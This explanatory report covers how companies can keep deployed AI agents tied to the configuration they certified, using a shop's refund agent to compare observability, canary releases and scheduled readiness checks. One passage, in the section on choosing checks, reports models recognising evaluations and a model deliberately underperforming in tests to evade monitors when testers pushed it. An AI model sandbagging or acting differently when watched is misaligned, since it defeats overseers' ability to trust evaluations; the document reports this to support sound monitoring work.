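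| Recorded by default, according to the documentation | Build and release platforms (20) | Model and agent platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the software or model package | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a deployment, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the package or configuration came from | 0 | 11 |
| Version label for all or most of the agent's configuration | 0 | **16** |
| Digest of the whole configuration | 0 | **0** |

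Some platforms come fairly close to recording exactly what was certified. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, calculates a digest that covers the model's weights, standing instructions and parameters, but not the serving settings. Anthropic's managed agents have a version number for the combination of model, instructions, tools and skills, but the number is a counter rather than a digest of its contents. Google's Vertex AI keeps unchangeable revisions of an agent, but they hold the addresses of files, so the files themselves can still change. On Vercel, a customer's team can change a routing rule to send requests to another model without creating a new deployment.

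The survey covers only what vendors write about their platforms. Azarang notes that the 16 is an upper limit because vendors may overstate what their platforms record. He is a single independent researcher with a mentu.ai email address. He used Anthropic's Claude for both rounds of grading, so the second round is a weaker check than a second person would be. The two rounds gave the same grades for the digest of the whole configuration on all 20 build and release platforms and on 23 of the 27 others. Taken by itself, the second round found no platform that records such a digest by default. Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

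Azarang expects that repeat to find no version label at OpenAI, because the company is moving away from keeping the record for its customers. OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling agents, in October 2025. A June 2026 update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced that the company would withdraw both Agent Builder and Evals, its product for testing agents, from 30 November 2026. OpenAI also plans to withdraw its stored, versioned prompts that day. Its *Migrate from prompt objects* advises customers to move prompts into their own code, where they have more control over review, testing and versions. That is sound advice for anyone who wants a digest, but it leaves customers to keep the record themselves. A shop that keeps its test results only in Evals also needs to copy them before the shutdown, or it will lose the evidence behind its certificate.

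### Releasing the version that passed

Microsoft's Foundry, another platform in the survey, gives each hosted agent numbered versions that nobody can edit. Even so, a team can test one version and release another. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, from October 2026, explains that Foundry sends users to the latest version by default, so a new candidate can go live as soon as someone creates it. Microsoft therefore advises teams to pin the version that users reach before creating the candidate.

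If the refund agent is on version 12, the shop first pins all customer traffic to version 12. It then creates version 13, records that number, and tests and promotes version 13. After the tests, it should not ask the platform for the "latest" version, because a colleague may have created version 14 in the meantime.

The right version can also run with the wrong settings. Microsoft notes that release pipelines, security software and people using the web portal can all change an agent's settings, so each setting needs an owner. It also treats each region as a separate release and tells teams to check the version, model, tools, settings and access in each. A shop that tests its agent in Europe and copies it to the United States would need to confirm that the same model version and tools are available there.

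Microsoft, which sells Foundry, writes that the advice comes from several production systems, but it gives no figures on how often teams release the wrong version. The order of work still makes sense and takes very little effort to follow.

### What an outsider can verify about a hosted model

The model is the hardest field to record, because the shop never sees it. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they checked offers a way to confirm that the model answering a customer's requests is the one in the provider's published safety tests. When a provider returns a model name with each answer, the customer has to trust that the name is right.

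Six of the nine developers publish safety comparisons between versions, but it is hard to connect the tests to the product. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't link them to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a dated version that customers can request. Anthropic comes closest to making this connection. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released version, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

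Release notes are of limited help. Eight of the nine providers publish them, but only three or four (the paper's text and scores give different counts) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

The same model may also behave differently depending on where a customer rents it. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven inference hosts, companies that run models for customers, often ones built by others. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers. Replicate identifies each deployment by a digest and keeps old deployments available, so a customer who noted the digest on the day of the tests can request the same deployment later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the deployment that the digest identifies, but nobody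 can reassign the digest to a different deployment, as they could with a name.

Customers can run some checks themselves. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for rented models, found only one method among those it covered that verifies a model's identity without the provider's help. The method compares the service's answers with answers from a reference copy of the model's weights. With about ten answers per prompt, its median power across a range of alterations was 77.4%, so it would miss a typical alteration more than a fifth of the time. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the customer has no reference copy and can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

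The shop therefore needs to collect those answers on the day it certifies the agent. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends a fixed set of prompts at intervals and tests whether the distribution of answers has changed. In controlled trials, it detected changes of model version, numerical precision and serving software. They note that the usual measures, such as speed and uptime, can look normal even when a different model is answering at the same address. Most of the team works at Project VAIL, so they have a stake in the monitor's success.

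Where a provider returns the probabilities behind each answer, the comparison can be very cheap. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" and requests one fragment of text in return. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. In trials on five small open models, the method separated altered copies from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915. But only 23% of the reachable model addresses on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned the probabilities.

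### Changes under an unchanged name

A fixed version name protects the shop from a provider moving an alias to a newer model, but it does not guarantee the same behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put the same moral questions to a hosted Claude model in June and August under the same fixed version. By August, the model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. It also reasoned before answering more often, in 59% of repeats in June and in all of them in August, when the researchers used the closest settings they could recover.

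One of the biases the study measured had halved by August, while a related one had not changed. A single average score could have hidden the change. For the refund agent, this is a reason to store sample answers for each kind of request (late parcels, damaged goods, attempted fraud) and compare each kind separately.

Faults in the software that serves a model can have a similar effect. *Test Before You Deploy* cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4's performance in August 2025. A model's standing instructions can also change. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with altered instructions three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

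The same problem affects remote tools. The shop can calculate a digest of the payment tool's description, including its accepted inputs and outputs, but not of the code on the tool owner's servers. Suppose the owner changes the tool so that it refunds store credit instead of money. The tool still accepts an order number and an amount, and it still returns "refund completed", so every digest in the shop's record still matches. Azarang acknowledges that two systems with identical digests can behave differently because of something outside the record.

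The only remedy is to record some of the tool's behaviour too. Before release, the shop can make a few refunds to a test account and keep the results with the certified configuration. If it later repeats those refunds and the account receives store credit instead, the shop knows that the tool has changed, even though the recorded interface still matches.

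## How readiness monitoring differs from observability and canary releases

A record of the certified configuration is useful only if someone compares the running agent with it. Most engineering teams already use observability and canary releases to monitor their software in production. Readiness monitoring uses much of the same data to decide whether the agent may keep operating under its existing approval.

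### What observability records

Observability tools store each task as a trace. A trace is made up of spans, each of which describes one operation, such as a request to the model or a call to a tool, with its start and end times. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in these records so that different vendors' tools can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields for generative AI, which include:

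- the agent's name and version
- the model that the agent requested and the model that answered
- each tool call, with its inputs and its result
- the documents that a search returned, each with at least an identifier and a relevance score
- the number of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge, and the time until the answer began
- scores from an evaluator, for teams that have some of their agent's answers scored.

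The request and response model fields help detect when an alias has started pointing to a different model version. In OpenTelemetry's example, the request field contains "gpt-4" and the response field contains "gpt-4-0613". The second name is still a label assigned by the provider, so it may not reveal every change to the model.

Many traces contain less than this list suggests. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the agent's instructions, messages and tool definitions are optional fields that a team has to switch on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool definitions can be large. With the default settings, a shop would know that its agent made a refund in four seconds, but not what the customer wrote.

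Commercial products turn these records into charts. IBM's *Now GA* announces monitoring for watsonx Orchestrate, the company's platform for building and running agents. The monitoring tools show success rates, response times, token use and costs, and let teams inspect individual transactions. They also show where conversations slowed down or users gave up. IBM writes that teams can use the product to verify that agents "remain accurate, safe, and efficient". The announcement does not define success, accuracy or safety, so each customer has to decide what they mean for its own agent.

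Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call soon becomes too expensive to be practical, and they advise companies to record more for high-stakes agents than for harmless ones. They point to network security, where engineers may log one data packet in 1,000. At that rate, the shop would keep records of two of the 2,000 tasks its refund agent handles each day.

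### What a complete trace leaves open

Suppose the shop does record everything. On Wednesday, version 13 of the refund agent looks up an order, finds the refund policy, pays the customer $48 and sends an email. The trace includes every step and shows no errors.

The trace alone doesn't show whether the customer was entitled to $48 or whether version 13 was allowed to pay refunds. If the certificate covers only version 12, the shop could discover the mismatch by comparing the version number in the trace with the one in the certificate. But OpenTelemetry's list has no field for a requirement, an approval or an expiry date, so the shop has to add that comparison itself.

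*Auditable Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction, separating observability and monitoring from the question of whether people can reconstruct an agent's behaviour, check it against policy and find the responsible component. The paper also notes that existing records often omit or poorly represent approvals, retries and handovers between agents.

Traces have two other gaps. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse typically cover a single application. If the payment company changes its refund tool, the shop's traces can show only the effects of the change, not the change itself. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no mention of protection against later editing in the published descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed. This may not matter to the shop's own engineers, but an outside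 auditor would have to trust whoever holds the traces.

### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a change that a team deploys to part of a service for a limited time and then evaluates. If the refund agent is moving from version 12 to version 13, the steps are as follows:

1. The shop chooses what to measure and how large a difference it will accept. Google advises using no more than about a dozen measures, starting with those that reflect problems users would notice.
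2. The shop runs version 13 alongside version 12 and sends it 5% of new conversations. Version 13 is the canary, and version 12 is the control. Each customer should stay with one version, because an answer from one affects the message that the other would receive next.
3. The shop measures both versions over the same hours and keeps their results separate. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate is then just 1%, which a team could mistake for ordinary noise.
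4. If the canary does much worse than the control, an engineer or a release tool sends all traffic back to version 12. Otherwise, the shop gives version 13 a larger share.

Google warns against evaluating a new version by replacing the old one completely and comparing the days before with the days after, because much else changes over time. If a courier strike begins during a canary, it affects both versions, so the shop can still compare them.

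A staged rollout repeats these steps on a growing scale. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes installing new software on a few machines in one data centre, then on all the machines there, and finally worldwide, with an observation period after each of the first two stages. If the software does not behave as expected, the installation tool removes it automatically.

In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of live requests, but no customer sees its answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses in clinical and research software, because staff can assess the answers without risk to patients. Shadow runs are harder with an agent that takes actions. The shop would have to disconnect version 13 from the payment system, or both versions might pay the same customer. The conversations also diverge after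 the first reply. If version 13 asks for a photograph of the damaged goods, the customer never sees the request and so doesn't send one.

There are good reasons to use canaries. Google attributes most of its incidents to new software or configurations. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, cites an estimate by Waze, the navigation company where Davidovich works, that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. A canary also limits the refund agent's possible losses. At 5% of traffic, version 13 could pay out at most $15,000 in three days, compared with $300,000 if it handled every task.

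But the shop cannot get that $15,000 back by returning to version 12. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that a rollback restores the agent's configuration but does not undo the agent's external actions. The paper is theoretical and includes no trial on a real agent, but this point does not depend on one.

### What a canary of 300 tasks can miss

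*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours. For the refund agent, which handles 2,000 tasks a day, that would be 100 to 400 tasks. A canary that receives 5% of the agent's tasks for three days would handle 300, which is within that range.

If version 13 fails a share p of its tasks and the failures are independent, the probability that at least one failure appears in the canary is 1 − (1 − p)^300.

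| How often version 13 fails | Chance of at least one failure in 300 tasks | Failures a day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 task in 200 | 78% | 10 |
| 1 task in 1,000 | **26%** | 2 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 3% | 1 every five days |

A failure that affects one task in 1,000 would therefore go undetected in about three out of four canaries. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the shop would need 2,995 tasks, the same number as in a pre-release test with no failures. At 5% of traffic, collecting them would take a month.

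The shop would also have trouble noticing an increase in a common failure. Suppose version 12 gets 2% of refunds wrong and version 13 gets 4% wrong. In 300 tasks, the shop should expect about 12 mistakes from version 13, up from 6 with version 12. If it rolls back whenever it counts 12 or more, it will catch the doubled error rate only about 54% of the time. It will also reject about 2% of versions that are no worse than the old one. Even this requires someone who can tell which refunds were mistakes.

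Measures that are easier to collect can mislead. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe five customer-support agents at Nubank, the digital bank where they work. They track customer satisfaction together with the share of requests that the agent settles without a human, because an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing difficult customers to people. They report that this share fell slightly for one agent and attribute the drop to temporary failures of requests to the model. A release rule based only on this share could have rejected a version that was otherwise an improvement.

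Small losses can also add up over several releases, because each canary compares the new version only with the last one. If each of ten releases makes the refund agent half a percentage point worse at lost parcels, all ten could pass their canaries and leave it five points worse than the agent the shop certified. Lonkar therefore proposes comparing the new version's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version, and replacing that earlier version only after a separate comparison.

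A canary release's result also reflects conditions on the days it ran. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that when the incoming data are changing, the comparison period is itself unstable. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that a version tested on past workloads may not handle current ones.

A canary also starts only when a team releases something, and more testing time would not change that. If the payment company adds an option to its refund tool, the shop has no new version to try on 5% of its customers. If a canary of version 13 is already running, both versions call the changed tool and may get worse together, in which case comparing them shows no difference. Google recognises this problem with shared systems and advises teams to check fixed targets as well as the difference between versions.

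### The three processes compared

| | Observability | Canary release | Readiness monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the agent do? | Is the new version worse than the current one? | May this agent go on doing this work? |
| What starts it | Every task | A release | **A schedule, a detected change or an expiry date** |
| Reference point | None needed, though a team may set alert levels | The current version, over the same hours | The certified configuration and the readiness contract |
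| Duration | As long as the agent runs | Hours or days | From promotion until the shop retires the agent |
| Output | Traces, charts and alerts | Continue, pause or roll back | Ready, not ready or unknown |
| Who acts | An engineer who investigates | The release team or its software | The agent's owner, or whoever can withdraw the approval |

### One reworded policy

Suppose the shop's refund policy reads "We refund parcels that have not arrived within 14 days." On Tuesday morning, someone in customer service changes this to "We may refund parcels that have not arrived within 14 days", only to make it sound less abrupt. The shop still intends to pay every such claim, but the agent reads "may" as permission to refuse and starts refusing a quarter of the claims for lost parcels. If a tenth of the agent's tasks are these claims, 50 customers a day don't get their money.

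The observability data for Tuesday look much like Monday's. The agent still searches the policy, and the document has the same identifier and perhaps the same relevance score. Every customer still gets a quick answer, without an error. If the shop records the full content of messages, the new sentence is in the traces, but somebody has to look for it. A chart of refunds per day would show a drop, which might trigger an alert if the shop had set one, but refunds also fall when the courier loses fewer parcels.

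No canary starts, because nobody released a new version of the agent. If one were already running, both versions would read the reworded policy and turn customers away. The shop could treat its policy as part of the agent and test each revision with a canary, which Google's method allows for changes to data. Each version of the agent would then need its own copy of the policy. Three days at 5% of traffic would include about 30 claims for lost parcels, with seven or eight refusals, so a team that compared refusals by type of claim would have a fair chance of noticing the problem. The shop can do this for documents it controls, but not for a courier's delivery records or a payment company's tool.

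With readiness monitoring, a scheduled check finds that the policy's digest no longer matches the one in the certified configuration. The change may be harmless, so the shop runs its stored test cases for lost parcels. The agent refuses claims that the readiness contract requires it to pay, so the verdict for this work is "not ready", and the owner can send lost-parcel claims to staff until someone restores the sentence. If the check runs every night, the agent will already have wrongly refused about 50 customers.

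The same check could also show that the contract is wrong. If the shop had decided to pay only some of these claims, the stored cases would contain out-of-date answers, and the owner would have to correct them before testing the agent again. No program can determine from the reworded sentence whether the shop intended to change which claims it pays.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a document is current, for example when another company hosts it. Levy and Berger give such cases a separate verdict, "readiness unknown", and ask the owner to test the source. They tried their prototype on only six scenarios and wrote the expected findings themselves, so the trial doesn't measure how often the prototype would be right. The separate verdict is still useful, because an unchecked source can look the same on a dashboard as one without problems.

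### The objection that this is observability with alerts

An engineer could reply that all of this is ordinary monitoring. The shop could record the policy's digest in every trace, run the test cases every night, and set an alert for any mismatch or failed case. The tools for this exist, and Levy and Berger accept that engineers already have robust monitoring for agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends almost the same thing under the heading of production monitoring. Teams would set targets for an agent's trustworthy behaviour, as they do for a service's uptime, and retest the agent when its pattern of tool calls drifts.

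The objection is right about the data and most of the software, but readiness monitoring adds three things that a team can leave out of an observability system without anyone noticing.

The first is a requirement that the shop sets in advance. Teams often set alerts to detect a departure from normal. If the agent has paid 4% of refunds wrongly since its first day, 4% is normal, and such an alert never goes off. The agent would fail a requirement of at most 2% on its first day.

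The approval also needs an expiry date. An alert usually depends on data arriving, so if the nightly tests stop because a password has expired, the alert may not go off. Engineers can add an alert for missing data, but someone still has to decide how long the agent may work without fresh evidence. The shop makes that decision in advance by setting an expiry date, after which the approval lapses unless someone renews it.

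Finally, somebody must have the authority to withdraw the approval. An engineer who receives an alert at night may be able to restart a server but not be allowed to stop refunds. Levy and Berger propose sending failures in important agents to an administrator and, where necessary, restricting the agents' use until they are ready again. An alert would have achieved little in the aerospace company's legal department, because nobody knew who should receive it.

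The objection is strongest where a team already has these powers and rules. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how Google manages agents that help its engineers deal with outages. Google tests the agents every night on recent real incidents and uses the results to monitor their quality and to hold back new releases. An agent's proposed fix counts as correct only if it exactly matches the action in the reference answer, such as rolling a particular program back to a particular version. At first a person approves the agents' actions, and the agents gain independence in steps. Automatic limits can interrupt them. This is Google's account of its own practice. A team that works this way has little reason to buy a separate readiness product. It would only need to make sure that each approval names an exact configuration and has an end date.

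A manager can tell whether the organisation has readiness monitoring or observability by asking what would happen to the agent's approval if every test and dashboard stopped for a month. If the agent would keep its full permissions, the organisation has only observability, however many alerts it has set.

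## Refreshing the evidence while the agent runs

An approval that expires needs fresh evidence before anyone can renew it. The shop can collect that evidence in five steps:

1. Write the readiness contract.
2. Choose a check for each of its conditions.
3. Set a time limit after which each result stops counting, and list the events that call for a new check sooner.
4. Score a sample of the agent's live work.
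5. Turn the results into a verdict.

### Writing the readiness contract

In Levy and Berger's approach, whoever creates an agent first registers its owner, its task, how critical it is and what it depends on, along with a few examples of good results. The contract turns this information into checkable conditions.

Their example is an agent that extracts information from technical documents. It counts as ready while its documents and search index are reachable, typical searches return current and relevant material, its tools run and return the expected fields, its output has the required structure, and the agent has a valid owner and someone to escalate problems to. If one of these conditions fails, the agent's next answer may still be right, but people should no longer treat the agent as fully ready.

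The table below takes the nine classes of failure that Levy and Berger list and gives each a condition for the refund agent.

| Failure class | What Levy and Berger check | A condition for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Availability, supported configuration, sensitivity to model changes | The provider returns the certified version name, and the stored sample prompts get similar answers |
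| Tools | Whether each tool runs and returns the right fields | A $1 refund reaches a test account as money |
| Document retrieval | Access to sources, and the results of typical searches | A search for "lost parcel" finds the certified policy |
| Permissions and credentials | Whether the required rights and tokens still work | The order-lookup token works, **and the refund limit is still $50** |
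| Output format | Required fields, format, completeness, language | Every refund record has an order number, an amount and a reason |
| Workflow and schedule | Order of steps, last successful run, notifications | The agent looks up the order before it pays |
| Substance of the answers | Typical requests, compared with the expected properties | The agent pays at least 57 of 60 stored claims that the policy covers |
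| Ownership | A valid owner, maintainer and escalation path | The named owner still works in customer service and confirms the role every quarter |
| Governance | Inventory, criticality, version history, audit trail, retirement rules | The approval names the running configuration and has an end date |

The refund limit is an addition to Levy and Berger's list. Their permission check confirms that an agent still has the rights it needs, but an agent that has gained extra rights would also pass. The list, which they do not claim is complete, also has no class for attacks, so the shop needs a further condition on fraud, such as requiring the agent to refuse every stored request to pay a stranger's card.

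A condition needs to state a number or a fact that can turn out to be false, such as "the agent handles 57 of 60 lost-parcel cases correctly." Almost any test result could fit "the agent handles lost parcels well."

The shop can check some conditions by reading files, but it has to run the agent to check others. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) identifies 14 operating requirements for agents on container platforms, which run programs in standard packages. One requirement concerns actions that the agent repeats after an interruption. A team needs evidence from the running system because the files do not show whether the repetition does harm. The paper gives its highest severity rating to damage that no retry, restart or manual repair can undo, including a repeated action outside the system. The shop would have to interrupt a refund on its test system and check the account to find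 out whether the refund agent pays twice after a crash.

### Choosing the checks

Five sources can supply the evidence. The quickest is a smoke test, which checks only whether something works at all.

| Source | What the shop does | When it has a result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | Calls each tool once on a test account | Within minutes | Covers the parts, not the agent's judgement |
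| Replayed fixed tasks | Runs stored requests with known answers | The same night | The requests grow old, and the model may recognise a test |
| Sampled live tasks | Has another model grade real conversations | The same day | The grader makes mistakes |
| Human review | Has staff check the order, the policy and the payment | After a day or more | Staff can read only a few tasks |
| Delayed outcomes | Counts disputed refunds and complaints | **After weeks or months** | Describes the agent as it was then |

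Replayed tasks stay the same from night to night, so a drop in the results probably comes from the agent or something it depends on. Live tasks include requests that nobody thought to store, but their results also change when customers ask for different things. If live failures rise during a courier strike while the replayed tasks go as well as before, the shop should look first at the new requests.

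Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. OpenAI says that awareness of evaluations limits what its alignment tests can establish about GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. The testers asked for this behaviour, so the result does not mean that Astra does it unprompted.

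The shop can reduce the problem by building its stored tasks from real conversations, with names and card numbers replaced. It can also compare the agent's results on replayed tasks with its results on live tasks of the same kind that humans have reviewed. If the agent gets 98% of replayed lost-parcel claims right but only 90% of similar live ones, and the gap persists, the replays are poor evidence of how the agent handles live work, whether or not the model recognises them.

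Delayed outcomes are the most accurate evidence about a refund, but the agent keeps running before they arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) examines fraud detection, where a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks later. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. In 120 days, the refund agent would complete 240,000 tasks, and the outcomes might describe a version that the shop had already replaced.

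Solozobov, an independent researcher, used about 590,000 card transactions to test whether indirect signals could fill a gap of 30 to 180 days. The combined signals detected every simulated change that altered the incoming data, but missed those that changed what the data meant without changing how it looked. For the refund agent, such a change could be fraudsters copying the wording of honest claims. Only the disputes or a careful investigation would expose them.

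Complaints also give a biased count of the agent's errors. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may complain, but one it overpays probably won't. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys, and the rest to answer mainly when unhappy.

### Setting time limits and triggers

There is no accepted timetable for these checks. Rao and colleagues list as open questions how often the checks should run and whether a fixed schedule or events should trigger them. One workshop participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

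The shop can at least calculate how many more failures a longer interval between checks would allow. Suppose a change makes the agent fail two more tasks in every hundred. If the change arrives at a random moment and the shop checks once a week, the next check is 3.5 days away on average. The agent completes 7,000 tasks in that time and fails 140 of them because of the change. With daily checks, the average wait is half a day, or 1,000 tasks, and the change causes 20 extra failures.

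These figures hold only if the next check catches the change. If each check independently has probability q of catching it, the average delay is the interval multiplied by (1/q − 1/2). The last column of the table uses q = 1/2.

| Interval | Average wait for the next check | Tasks in that time | Extra failures if the next check catches the change | Extra failures if each check catches it half the time |
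|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7,000 | **140** | 420 |
| Daily | 12 hours | 1,000 | **20** | 60 |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 42 | about 1 | 2 or 3 |

The shop can also work out how often to check from the number of extra failures it will accept. If such a change causes 40 failures a day and the shop will accept 40 on average before detecting it, the average delay can be one day, so a reliable check every two days would be enough. A weaker check would have to run more often. A set of 60 stored tasks is a weak check for a two-point change, which would add only about one failure per run.

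Levy and Berger point out that frequent checks also add expense, delays and noise, and they recommend light checks for informal agents and stricter contracts for legal, financial or customer-facing ones. Intervals can differ within one contract too. A program can compare digests every hour at almost no expense, while the shop might replay stored tasks every night, have staff review live work every week and confirm the owner every quarter.

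Some events should trigger an immediate check. For the refund agent, these include a changed digest, a new model name in the provider's answers, a new tool description, a change to the account's rights, a sudden shift in the kinds of request, and a single confirmed payment to a stranger. Which checks to repeat depends on what changed, and a changed tool needs its own round of tests.

A team needs scheduled checks as well as triggers. *Evidence-Governed Deployment Readiness for Networked Agents on Industrial OT Infrastructure* (Nath, Sathyavageeswaran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for factory networks that reads configuration files and event logs. When the monitor finds a change, it reassesses the requirements that the change may affect, and if the status of any of them changes, it reassesses every requirement. It can't detect a change that leaves no record, such as a firewall rule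 that silently disappears, so the paper adds a scheduled snapshot of the whole network, which is compared with the recorded changes.

Each result also needs a maximum age. If the replayed tasks run every night and their results count for 48 hours, the last result still counts after one missed night. After a second missed night, the shop should record the condition as having no evidence, even if the last result was a pass.

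### Scoring live work

The grader (many papers call it a judge) is a language model that receives the conversation, the order and the policy, and flags tasks it classifies as wrong.

Suppose the agent fails 5% of its tasks. The grader catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good work. Over 2,000 tasks, the numbers are:

| | Grader flags the task | Grader accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
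| The agent failed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The agent did well | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | **175** | 1,825 | 2,000 |

The grader flags 8.75% of the tasks, and 95 of the 175 flags (54%) are false. If the agent improved until it failed only 1% of tasks, the same grader would flag 5.75%, and 86% of the flags would be false. A manager who treated the flag rate as the failure rate would overestimate failures in both cases.

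If the shop knows the grader's two error rates, it can correct the total:

true failure rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here, that gives (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 3.75% / 75% = 5%. The correction estimates how many tasks failed, but not which ones. Staff still have to read the flagged tasks and a random sample of the accepted ones, because the 20 missed failures are among the accepted tasks. A sample of 100 would contain about one of them.

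The result also depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If that rate is really 6%, the same flags mean the agent fails 3.7% of tasks. Suppose the shop measured it on 200 tasks that staff had judged good, and the grader flagged ten. The measured rate is 5%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be between about 2.4% and 9%. At 9%, the formula gives a failure rate below zero. The shop would need to test its grader on many more than 200 tasks before relying on the correction.

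False flags take up reviewers' attention too. Srikumar and Nguyen describe security analysts who receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They add that a reviewer needs to know the field to judge whether an agent's decision was defensible.

The grader may change too, because the shop probably rents that model as well. If the grader starts to flag 7% of good work instead of 5%, the flag rate rises to 10.65%. The old correction would give a failure rate of 7.5%, although the agent still fails 5% of its tasks. The shop might roll back a version that had nothing wrong with it.

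*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two causes. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of items, and the shop keeps their scores. The current grader then scores items from this set at regular intervals. The agent cannot affect these items, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores shifts, the grader has changed.

Li tested this on two existing collections of human-scored texts, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries, with 60 simulated runs for each condition. With 200 fixed items, one of which the grader rescored after every five new texts, the method detected a real change in the grader's model version in all 60 runs on answers and in 50 on summaries. With 50 fixed items and one rescored after every 20 new texts, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each collection.

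A harsher grader causes more confusion, because falling scores look like worse work by the agent. When Li gave the grader a stricter prompt, the method identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on answers and in every run on summaries. This required waiting for up to 300 more texts before attributing the change to the agent. Li is the paper's only author and inserted the changes at a known point, so an organization should expect less clear results on its own data.

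### Looking often without constant false alarms

Suppose the shop tests every week whether the agent's failure rate has risen, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If nothing changes for a year and the 52 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Daily tests would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the risk per weekly test to about 0.1% would keep the risk for the whole year near 5%, but such a strict test would miss many real changes, and the shop would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

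Li measured the problem on streams in which nothing changed. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated with every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of answers and 67% of the streams of summaries. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated testing, raised one in about 3%.

The shop can run a simple sequential test by hand to detect a rise in the agent's failure rate from 2% to 4%. Staff check a random sample of tasks.

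1. It starts a score at 1.
2. If a checked task failed, it multiplies the score by 2, because a failure is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%.
3. If the task went well, it multiplies the score by 0.98, which is 96% divided by 98%.
4. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the accepted risk of 5%.

While the true failure rate is 2%, the multiplier averages 1 (0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 1), so the average score does not grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, no matter how often or for how long the shop looks. If the failure rate is 4% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 checked tasks on average, which takes four days if staff check 100 a day.

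Researchers also use this kind of test within a single task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which compares how well a task's scores so far fit past failures and past successes, and stops the task when the ratio between the two reaches a limit. If the score patterns for failures and successes are known exactly, the chance of stopping a successful task stays below the chosen risk, however many steps the task takes.

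A long healthy period makes the shop's simple test slow to detect a later decline. After 1,000 checked tasks at a 2% failure rate, the score would typically be about 0.002. If the agent then became worse, the score would take about 800 more tasks just to return to 1. The shop can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test will then eventually raise a false alarm, so the shop has to choose a limit that keeps false alarms rare enough, such as one a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in general as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. It also cites work suggesting that a fixed starting point may not suit agents that learn or face people who adapt to them.

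The shop could use the grader's flags instead of human checks. With the error rates given earlier, a rise in failures from 2% to 4% would raise the flag rate only from 6.5% to 8%. The test would need about 1,800 tasks on average, over four times as many as with human checks. But the grader can score all 2,000 tasks a day, so the alarm would come in less than a day. Staff could then check whether the agent or the grader had changed.

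The shop should run a separate test for each important kind of request. In Li's trial, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, even when the better grader scored 30% of the texts. Separate tests for each topic detected it with the same amount of grading. Each test needs a higher limit to keep the total risk of a false alarm the same. With five kinds of request, the shop would raise the limit from 20 to 100.

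### Reaching a verdict

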